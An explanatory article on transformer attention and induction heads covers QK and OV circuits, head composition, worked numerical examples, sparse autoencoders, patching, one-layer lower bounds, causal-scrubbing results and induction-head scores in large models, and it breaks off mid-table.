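# Induction heads and the problem of explaining attention in language models

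## How an attention head works, and what researchers call a feature

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude produce text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Almost all of them are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017 that alternates between layers that process each token separately and attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each attention layer consists of many small units called attention heads, which run in parallel. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that uses the numbers inside a trained model to try to work out which computation produced a given output. Perhaps its best-known finding about attention is the discovery of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

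Researchers can describe fairly well what information an attention head moves from one token to another. It is harder to explain why the head attends to one token rather than another, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* opens with the claim that the field lacks tools for doing so.

### The residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, an entry in a learned table. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream. Later work builds on the account of it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic, who studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no parts other than attention. They compare the stream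 to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. At any depth, the vector equals the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

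The stream can carry many pieces of information at once. It is a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head typically works with 64 or 128, so two heads can use different directions and never interact. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between positions. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but without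 attention, a model could predict the next token only from the current one.

### One head, written out

Take one head and two positions: the query position q, where the head is about to add something, and a key position k, which is q itself or any position before it. Call the residual-stream vectors there x_q and x_k. The head first computes an attention score,

s(q,k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k / √d,

where d is the size of the head (the 64 or 128 above). Softmax then turns all the scores of one query into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum over all positions j up to q:

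A(q,k) = exp s(q,k) / Σ_j exp s(q,j).

The weights are positive and add up to one. Together, for all queries, they form the head's attention pattern, and to "attend" to a position means nothing more than to give it a large weight. Finally the head adds this vector to the stream at q:

output(q) = Σ_k A(q,k) W_OV x_k.

Researchers call the part of the head that sets the weights the QK circuit, and the part that determines what the head adds the OV circuit. Each of the two matrices is a product of smaller ones. In W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, the matrix W_Q compresses x_q into a short query vector, W_K compresses x_k into a short key vector, and the score is their dot product. In W_OV = W_O W_V, the matrix W_V compresses x_k into a short value vector, and W_O expands that vector to the length of the stream. *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (2025) stresses that both products have low rank, so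 they respond to only a few of the stream's many directions. Notation varies between papers. Elhage and colleagues leave out the division by √d. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) keeps it but writes vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the matrices.

A layer's heads run independently and the model adds up their outputs. Because a head splits its work between two circuits, it makes a characteristic error. Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV circuit receives only the word "keep". The QK circuit can make the effect stronger or weaker but cannot change which words it favours.

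The formulas simplify real models. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer (layer normalisation), and Elhage and colleagues fold most of that operation into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves one variable scaling factor per vector. The formulas also omit information about position, which models add to the queries and keys by several different methods. Newer models also change the attention layer itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives as examples the grouped-query attention of Llama 3 and the multi-head latent attention of DeepSeek-V3.

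### A head with three positions

This example uses a head small enough to compute by hand, with d = 1 and a residual stream of two numbers per position. Its query is the second number in x_q, its key is the first number in x_k, and its value is the second number in x_k. The head adds its result to the first number at the query position. The text has three tokens, and the query position is 3. The vector there is (0, 1), so the query is 1.

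| Position | Vector | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.66 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

The head's output is the sum of the last column, 2.75.

If the second number at position 1 changes from 4 to 8, the queries and keys stay the same, and so do the attention weights. The contribution of position 1 doubles to 5.32, and the output rises to 5.41. With the weights fixed, the output is always linear in the residual stream, so doubling an input doubles its contribution, and the contributions of several inputs add up. Elhage and colleagues use this linearity in a method known as frozen attention. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then again with the recorded patterns held constant. In a model that has only attention layers, the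 logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, and each token's share in the prediction is well defined. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same step to build attribution graphs, which map the contributions behind one output on one prompt.

An attention score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the query-side vector when the key side is fixed, and linear in the key-side vector when the query side is fixed. For example, if the scores are 2, 1, 0, doubling the query from 1 to 2 changes them to 4, 2, 0, and doubling the keys as well changes them to 8, 4, 0. This makes a score harder to explain, because a property of the key position adds to it only in combination with something at the query position that W_QK matches to it.

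Softmax then makes the positions depend on one another. If the first number at position 2 changes from 1 to 3 and the other original numbers stay the same, position 2's score rises to 3, its weight rises to 0.71, and the weight of position 1 shrinks to 0.26. The output falls from 2.75 to 1.07. The numbers at position 1 have not changed, and position 2 has a value of zero in both cases, so it lowered the output only by taking weight away from position 1. A calculation that kept the original weights fixed would show no effect.

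Because the weights must add up to one, only the differences between a query's scores affect them. Adding 5 to every score for one query leaves its weights unchanged, so a large score does not guarantee a large weight. Elhage and colleagues caution that QK values for different query vectors are not comparable and that no way of normalising them is clearly right.

### How heads in different layers combine

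A head in a later layer computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that already contains the outputs of earlier heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes three ways an earlier head can affect a later one, following Elhage and colleagues. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output passes through the later head's query matrix, and in K-composition it passes through the key matrix. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition, the output passes through the value matrix, which changes what the later head moves but not where it attends.

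The algebra is short. Write e for a token's embedding and h for what one first-layer head has added at the same position, so that a second-layer head receives e + h. Its score, without the √d, is

(e_q + h_q)ᵀ W_QK (e_k + h_k) = e_qᵀ W_QK e_k + h_qᵀ W_QK e_k + e_qᵀ W_QK h_k + h_qᵀ W_QK h_k.

The term with e on both sides compares the two tokens directly. The term with h_q and e_k is Q-composition, the term with e_q and h_k is K-composition, and the term with h on both sides combines the two. Since h_k is a weighted sum over the positions up to k, a position can get a high score through K-composition because of a token before it.

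V-composition has a simpler result, because the two heads act as one unit, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, a head that attends to the previous clause and a head that attends to a clause's subject could together pick out the subject of the previous clause. Researchers can still study V-composition when they freeze the attention patterns, but not Q- and K-composition, which act only by changing those patterns.

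Researchers can use the weights alone to estimate how strongly two heads compose. For K-composition, Elhage and colleagues multiply the later head's W_QK by the earlier head's W_OV, take the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and divide it by the norms of the two original matrices. They then subtract the value that random matrices of the same shape would give.

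### Features and the dictionaries that find them

To say what a head responds to, researchers need to describe what the vectors contain. Single neurons are a poor basis for this because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. Barez and colleagues define a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in a model's activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. In practice, most studies treat a feature as a direction. Its strength on a given token is then a single number, and the activation vector is roughly the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation, but they cite cases it does not fit, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces.

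A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to encode many more features than they have dimensions. This would explain why a single neuron can respond to unrelated concepts, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons.

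A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to separate the features again. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder D multiplies each remaining coefficient by a learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild h. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

that is, the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The learned directions are the candidate features, and researchers label them by looking at the texts that activate them most.

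These dictionaries have two known faults. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed, often fewer than half of the features reappear. A general feature can also fail to activate where a specific one has absorbed part of its direction. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay at zero on the word "short" because a feature for "short" is active instead. Any explanation of attention that uses dictionary features inherits both problems.

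An autoencoder describes a vector but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output, so its features can replace the layer's computation. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model, with 10 million features, replaced the MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The attention layers were left unchanged in this test, with no features to describe them.

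### Ablation, patching and steering

The claim that a head or a feature matters is causal, so researchers test it by changing activations while the model runs. The crudest change is ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with zero or with its average over many texts. Zero-ablating the head in the example above would remove the whole 2.75.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. The researcher picks a measure M of the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and records activations on an altered prompt. The researcher then copies one component's recorded activation into the run on the original prompt, and the size of the resulting change in M is that component's effect. Path patching does the same for a single connection between two components. The effect depends heavily on which quantity the researcher copies.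 Suppose the altered run is the one in which position 2 had a first number of 3. Copying only its attention weights into the original run lowers the output to 1.07, while copying only its value vectors leaves it at 2.75.

Steering changes the stream from h to h + αv, where v is the added vector and α sets its strength. The vector may be a feature's direction, or the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Arditi and colleagues (discussed by Barez and colleagues) built one from prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, and used it to strongly change how often the model refused. A steering vector that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Even a reliable effect is limited evidence about mechanism, because the added vector can act on several features at once, or by a route that the model does not use without intervention.

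## How an induction head copies an earlier token

When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" comes up again, "Sally" is a good guess for the next token. An induction head produces this guess by attending from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copying it. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in one of their two-layer toy models and used the model's weights to work out how the heads operate. The induction heads in that model depend on a previous-token head in the first layer, which attends one position back and records which token came before.

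### The circuit in two steps

The previous-token head runs first. At every position k, it attends to position k − 1 and adds h_k = P e_{k−1} to the residual stream, where P is the head's OV matrix and e_k is the embedding of the token at position k. The stream at k then holds the token's own embedding and, in other directions, a record of the token before it. The head that Elhage and colleagues found also gives some weight to the current token and to the token two positions back.

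To attend one position back, the head has to match positions rather than words. The models in that work add a position vector made of sines and cosines to the inputs of the queries and keys. For a single frequency ω, the vector for position p is (cos ωp, sin ωp). The matrix W_QK can rotate the query's vector back by one position, so that its dot product with the key's vector is cos(ω(q − 1 − k)), where q and k are the query and key positions. This is largest at k = q − 1, and combining several frequencies gives other positions lower scores.

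The induction head runs in the second layer. Its query comes from the current token, and its key comes from the record that the previous-token head has added. The K-composition term of its score is therefore

e_qᵀ W_QK h_k = e_qᵀ W_QK P e_{k−1},

which compares the current token with the token before position k. Suppose that the product W_QK P gives a high number when the two tokens are the same and a low number when they differ. Then the position just after an earlier copy of the current token gets the highest score. The head's OV circuit reads the token at that position, e_k, and raises its logit.

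The attention score depends on "Aunt" and the output depends on "Sally", so the head can copy "Sally" even if the two words never occurred together in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that this rule works for any pair of tokens, whereas a table of word statistics covers only the pairs in it.

### Four tokens worked through

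Suppose the text is "Aunt Sally smiled Aunt" and the vocabulary contains only these three words. The stream has six numbers at each position. The first three mark the token at that position, and the last three mark the token before it. The previous-token head copies the first three numbers at each position into the last three at the next position. Nothing comes before position 1, so we assume the head adds nothing there. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer circuits, allows the same exception for heads that can attend only to strictly earlier positions.

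The induction head now computes its scores at position 4. An earlier position scores 8 if its recorded previous token matches the current token, and 0 otherwise. The head copies with strength 5, so an attention weight of 1 on a token would raise that token's logit by 5.

| Position | Token | Recorded previous token | Score | Weight | Added to the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aunt | none | 0 | 0.0003 | Aunt: 0.002 |
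| 2 | Sally | Aunt | 8 | 0.999 | Sally: 4.995 |
| 3 | smiled | Sally | 0 | 0.0003 | smiled: 0.002 |
| 4 | Aunt | smiled | 0 | 0.0003 | Aunt: 0.002 |

The attention weight on "Sally" is e^8 / (e^8 + 3) = 0.999, because e^8 is about 2,981 and each of the other three positions contributes e^0 = 1. The logit for "Sally" is 5 × 0.999 = 4.995. If nothing else in the model affects the logits, "Sally" gets a probability of about 98.7%.

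If we remove the previous-token head, the induction head keeps the same matrices, but its keys no longer contain a record of the preceding token to match, so all four scores are 0 and all four weights are 1/4. "Sally" and "smiled" each get a logit of 1.25. "Aunt" gets 2.5 because it stands at two positions, and its probability is about 64%, so the model repeats "Aunt". A calculation that freezes the attention pattern treats the original weight of 0.999 as given, so it leaves out the match that produced that weight.

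A real induction head would probably fail differently. Elhage and colleagues report that when there is no earlier copy of the current token, their induction heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect, because heads tend to have small value vectors there. If we add a start token to the example, with a score of 4 and a value of zero, the matching token still gets 98% of the weight. But if the last word is "waved", which has not appeared before, the start token gets 93% of the weight and the head adds less than 0.1 to any logit.

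Long texts make the match harder to pick out. In a context of 2,048 tokens, the size that Elhage and colleagues used, a score of 8 for the right position and 0 for every other position would give the right one a weight of only 0.59. To keep the weight constant, the score has to rise by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) each time the context doubles.

### Evidence from the weights

Elhage and colleagues looked for the circuit by measuring how strongly each first-layer head composes with each second-layer head. Most pairs composed less than random matrices would. The previous-token head stood out because several second-layer heads read its output through their keys, and these were the induction heads.

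They later corrected the diagram that showed this. Their software had reordered the matrices in the product before taking the Frobenius norm, a shortcut that is valid for eigenvalues but not for this norm. The faulty number happened to measure how much an induction head builds its query from the directions the previous-token head writes to, so it picked out induction and hid other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-step circuit is the simplest form of an induction head, and even this small model contains more complicated ones.

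A high composition score shows only that one head reads another's output. An induction head must also give high attention scores to identical tokens and copy the token it attends to. To test for both, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices until each had one row and one column per vocabulary token, then examined the eigenvalues. An eigenvector of such a matrix is a combination of tokens that the matrix only scales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue in the OV circuit means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own logits. A positive eigenvalue in the K-composition term means that a group of tokens in the query scores highly against the same group in the record of previous tokens.

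A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the two-layer model, the induction heads all had extremely positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads for their strong K-composition, but they argue that this does not make the result circular, because strong composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and the selection did not favour positive ones in the OV circuit.

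A head can have positive eigenvalues without copying every token. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the first token lowers its own logit by 1. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues call the eigenvalue test imperfect for this reason, though they found that it agreed with their inspection of individual entries.

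They also tested the behaviour directly on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help predict such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Olsson and colleagues later used this test to define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current one and raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a head can meet it without using the two-step circuit.

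In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) separated the two layers' contributions. They trained a two-layer model on a task that requires copying from the context, and it reached 99.99% accuracy. They then removed the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors from a normal run. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so by the end of training the first-layer heads contributed almost entirely through what the second layer did with their output. Earlier in training, these heads had also helped directly.

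### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the heads compute their keys before any head has added anything to the residual stream. The key for "Sally" can therefore depend on the word "Sally" and its position, but not on the word before it. Olsson and colleagues explain that an induction head's score has to depend on the preceding word.

A one-layer model can instead learn a skip-trigram, a pattern of three tokens in which the first may appear anywhere earlier in the text. For example, the skip-trigram "Sally … Aunt Sally" raises the logit of "Sally" when "Sally" has already appeared and the current token is "Aunt". This gives the right answer in the four-token text, but the model must have learned from its training data that "Sally" can plausibly follow "Aunt". The pattern would also raise the logit of "Sally" if the text had mentioned only an "Uncle Sally". The model has no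 such pattern for a surname it has never seen after "Aunt".

Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied in this way. Some came close to induction. The model's tokeniser treats "Ralph" as one token after a space but otherwise splits it into "R" and "alph". These heads attended from "R" back to the whole word and raised the logit of "alph". This works because the model has stored how particular names split into tokens, so it does not work for arbitrary sequences.

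Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the architecture. In what they call a smeared-key model, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before:

new key_j = σ k_j + (1 − σ) k_{j−1},

where training sets σ to a value between 0 and 1 for each head. With σ near 0, "Sally" has the key that "Aunt" would have had, and no previous-token head is necessary. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, which ordinary one-layer models hardly learn to do. The result supports the view that ordinary one-layer models fail because their keys lack the previous token.

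#### A lower bound on size

A large enough one-layer model could still succeed by brute force. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define the task as outputting, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a special symbol if there is no earlier copy. They prove that a one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision can do this for sequences of length n only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows with the logarithm of n.

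The two-step circuit described above does not quite solve this strict task. If "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt Polly" have both appeared, the two names get nearly equal weights, regardless of which came last. Yang and colleagues break such ties by adding to each score a tiny bias that depends on position.

The proof uses a two-person communication problem. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice can send Bob one message, and he must then name her i-th bit. Since Alice does not know i, her message must contain at least k bits.

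Sanford and colleagues turn this into a text of 2k + 1 tokens. Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the text ends with another question mark. If Alice has the bits 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. At the last position, a model that solves the induction task must output the token after the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

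Suppose a one-layer transformer can do this. Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average of value vectors over all positions. Alice can compute her share alone, because the scores and values at her positions depend only on her bits and on the final question mark, which both know. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average over her positions (m numbers) and the logarithm of the sum of her exponentiated scores (one number). Bob combines these with his own share to get the answer. Up to a constant factor, her message is h × m × p bits long. It must contain at least k bits, so h × m × p must grow in proportion to k, and therefore to n.

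The argument fails in a two-layer model because, after the first layer, the stream at each of Alice's positions can contain a record of the previous token, which Bob chose. Alice can therefore no longer compute her share alone.

The theorem describes how the product of heads, stream width and precision must grow with context length, and the bound is weak at ordinary sizes. A layer with 12 heads, a stream of 768 numbers and 16 bits of precision has a product of about 147,000, far above the 2,048 tokens of context in the work of Elhage and colleagues, so the bound does not rule out a one-layer solution at that scale. The theorem also does not establish whether training would find a solution if one exists, though Sanford and colleagues mention experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task and two-layer models were not.

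*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the positive result for two layers to higher-order induction heads, which predict a token from what followed earlier copies of the last k tokens instead of just the last token. Earlier work had shown that three layers with one head each are enough for every k, and the paper proves that two layers are enough.

#### Training on a task with nothing to memorise

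In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) trained models on a task with no word statistics. The context is a sequence of random vectors drawn independently from the same normal distribution. One of them, at a randomly chosen position, is correlated with the query vector at the end. The model has to output a fixed linear transformation of the vector right after the correlated one. Because every example uses new vectors, a stored table like that of the skip-trigrams is useless.

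They trained models with the GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures, mostly on contexts of 8 or 16 vectors. Llama 3 models with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved the task, and the one-layer model did not. Its heads showed slight previous-token and induction behaviour, but it had no way to combine the two. In a two-layer model, the error fell sharply as the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads.

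This failure occurred with very short contexts, where the lower bound is weak. Lack of composition therefore explains it better than lack of size, although results from one training set-up cannot rule out that some one-layer model would learn the task.

The circuit also worked on other data. Gonon and colleagues froze the attention layers of a trained model, replaced its input and output layers, and trained only the new layers on images of handwritten characters. The task was to find an earlier copy of a character and give the label next to it. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation used by a model trained from scratch, which suggests that the heads had learned to match and copy in general, not only on random vectors.

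### A variant that matches through positions

Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head, which uses the position of the current token's earlier occurrence. In the four-token text, a first-layer head at position 4 attends to the earlier "Aunt" and copies its position, 1, into the stream at position 4. The second-layer head turns this into a query for the next position, 2, attends to "Sally" there and copies it. The first-layer head must avoid attending to position 4 itself, because that token is also "Aunt".

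Here the first-layer head changes the query at the last token instead of the key at "Sally", so the two heads interact through Q-composition. Both circuits can produce the same attention pattern and output. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out whether the information about the match enters through the second-layer head's queries or its keys, for example by patching each separately.

The pointer method works only if the stream contains positions that a head can copy. Elhage and colleagues' models add position vectors only when computing queries and keys, so those models could not use this circuit. Models with rotary embeddings, a popular method that also keeps positions out of the stream, cannot use it either. When the stream does contain positions, the operations are not difficult to build. Yang and colleagues include a construction that looks up the value at a given position,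 as the second-layer head does here.

### How much of the behaviour the simple circuit explains

The weights show that the two-step circuit exists, but not how much of an induction head's effect comes from it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this with a method it calls causal scrubbing. Researchers state a hypothesis about which inputs to each component matter, then run the model with all other inputs replaced by the values they take on an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict the next token about as well as before.

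The test model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. The researchers identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns. They measured the loss (the model's prediction error) only after tokens for which induction is more useful than ordinary two-word statistics. The loss was 0.160 in the normal model and 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs came from an unrelated text. A hypothesis about the induction heads has to recover this difference of 0.053.

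The naive hypothesis was the simplest form of the two-step circuit, in which the induction heads' queries and values come only from token embeddings, and their keys come only from what the previous-token head copies from one position back. It recovered just 35% of the difference. The researchers then relaxed the hypothesis in several ways.

| What the hypothesis allows | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
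|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the real attention patterns of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
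| Also two typical patterns for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first change accounts for the many first-layer heads that give some weight to the current token and so alter its representation in a regular way. The induction heads' matrices can adjust for this alteration, but the naive test removed it. The second change allows for longer matches. The tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and an induction head may have a stronger effect at the second "urs" if "D" came before it both times. This agrees with the corrected diagram of Elhage and colleagues, in which some induction heads also use a head that attends to several previous tokens.

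The hypothesis recovered the most, 91%, when the researchers left the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads untouched. They were dissatisfied because the hypothesis no longer described what those heads do. The three other heads often attend to every copy of the current token. All copies have the same embedding in the first layer, so the output is nearly the same as if the heads attended only to the current token. When the researchers built this simplification into the queries and returned to the stricter test for the keys, the hypothesis still recovered 86%.

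The last change accounts for irregularities in the previous-token head. In "I've", for example, the head attends from "ve" past the apostrophe to "I", and it behaves unusually around quotation marks, full stops, and the words "a", "an" and "to". The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical ones, which raised the total to 89%, although they say their sorting rule is clearly somewhat wrong.

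The percentages are positions on a scale that can go below 0 or above 100, not shares of the behaviour, so the figure of 35% does not mean that some other algorithm accounts for the remaining 65%. The first change alone raised the figure to 62%, largely by restoring the average effect of other heads, which does not require a different way of finding the earlier token. But the result is evidence against the simple circuit as a full account of where these heads attend. The queries were its weakest part. When their only input was the current token's embedding, the model recovered about half of the difference. The percentages also apply only to tokens chosen because induction helps there, and the same hypotheses recovered less when the researchers measured the loss on all tokens.

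## Induction heads in large models and their part in in-context learning

In a two-layer model, researchers can multiply out the weight matrices and check whether a head matches and copies as the circuit requires. This is much harder in a model with dozens of layers and an MLP layer after each attention layer, so researchers identify induction heads in large models by what the heads do on test sequences. Olsson and colleagues adopted this approach to test the claim that induction heads produce most of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to do better on later text without any change to its weights.

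### A circuit and a behaviour under one name

The term "induction head" now has two meanings. In the mechanistic sense, it means a head that carries out the second step of the two-step circuit. In the behavioural sense, it means any head that passes the test on repeated random tokens, whatever mechanism it uses. Nearly all the evidence on large models is about induction heads in the behavioural sense.

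Researchers measure the behaviour with two scores. The prefix-matching score, also called the induction score, describes where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, write a sequence of 50 random tokens twice. They then average, over all i, the attention weight

A(position of token i in the second copy, position of token i + 1 in the first copy).

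A score of 1 means the head always puts all its attention weight on the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. The copying score measures how much the head's output raises the logit of the attended token compared with other tokens.

Olsson and colleagues require both prefix matching and copying, but later studies often use only prefix matching. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends this choice with a result by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads in order of their copying scores, lowest first. Total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the start, which suggests that nearly all heads copy to some degree, so copying does not single out induction heads. However, prefix matching alone also admits heads that copy weakly. One example from Olsson and colleagues has a prefix-matching score of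 0.85 and a copying score of only 0.20.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) used random tokens and found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) used passages from simple children's stories and labelled five heads of a small model as induction heads at scores between 0.19 and 0.25.

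Heads with high prefix-matching scores are easy to find. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores from 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. But heads that match longer contexts or follow position pointers can score just as well, so a high score does not show that a head uses the two-step circuit. That circuit was already an incomplete explanation in Redwood Research's two-layer model, so there is little reason to assume that it fully explains a head in the 28th layer of a large model.

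The test sequences are also unusual, because repetition is almost the only regularity a head can use. A head that does something more complicated on ordinary text may fall back on induction here. For example, GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of the heads involved score high on both measures, but they contribute mainly by steering the last heads in the circuit away from "John", via other heads, rather than by copying a name to the output.

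The scores can also miss heads that depend on distant context. Researchers can test for this dependence by replacing the distant text in one head's input with unrelated text and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. In GPT-2 small, some heads that depend on distant context by this test score low on the induction measures, and it is unclear what they do.

Crosbie and Shutova call the heads they study "behavioural" induction heads and note that only a mechanistic analysis could confirm them as true ones. Barez and colleagues accept that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, but consider the core principle to be the same, namely that information moves between layers and heads use it to retrieve tokens by matching repeated sequences. The scores support this description of what the heads achieve, but do not identify the earlier heads that make the match possible. To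 identify those, a researcher would need to patch the induction head's queries and keys.

### Heads that are easy to confuse with induction heads

Several other kinds of head also use earlier tokens, but they differ from induction heads in where they attend or what they add.

| Head | Where it attends | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | The token after an earlier copy of the current token | A higher logit for the attended token |
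| Duplicate-token head | The earlier copy itself | Information that the current token is a repeat |
| Successor head | A token that belongs to an ordered series, such as "Monday" | A higher logit for the next item, "Tuesday" |
| Retrieval head | The passage in a long text that holds the answer to a question | A higher logit for the attended token |

In "Aunt Sally smiled Aunt", a duplicate-token head attends from the last token to the first "Aunt". A successor head differs mainly in its OV circuit, which converts one token into another rather than copying it. A retrieval head's OV circuit copies, like an induction head's, but its QK circuit does not need an earlier copy of the current token. If a long document mentions that a meeting is in Oslo and ends with a question about the location, the head can attend to "Oslo" even though the words before it differ from those in the question. One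 head can belong to several of these categories, because the categories describe behaviour on particular texts.

### When several earlier tokens match

The simple circuit gives nearly equal weight to all matching positions, but trained heads can be more selective. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) examined five induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, using a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. One head attended most to the latest repetition, another attended most to the first, and a third attended to all of them about equally. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it.

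They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each one three times in random order. Most of the heads preferred the version that matched the current one. One head attended to all versions at first and to the matching version later, which Saanum and Schulz interpret as a sign of learning within the text. A simpler explanation is that the head compares several preceding tokens and has few matching repetitions to attend to early in the sequence. The results come from a short conference paper on one model, so they show that induction heads vary but not how common each kind is.

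*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves by construction that a two-layer induction circuit can combine evidence from contexts of different lengths. Suppose a head adds β to an earlier position's score for each token before it that matches the current context. The text ends in "my Aunt", and earlier it contained "my Aunt Sally", "her Aunt Polly" and "the old dog". "Sally" has two matching tokens before it, "Polly" has one and "dog" has none. If we consider only these three positions, the weights are as follows.

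| β | Sally | Polly | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

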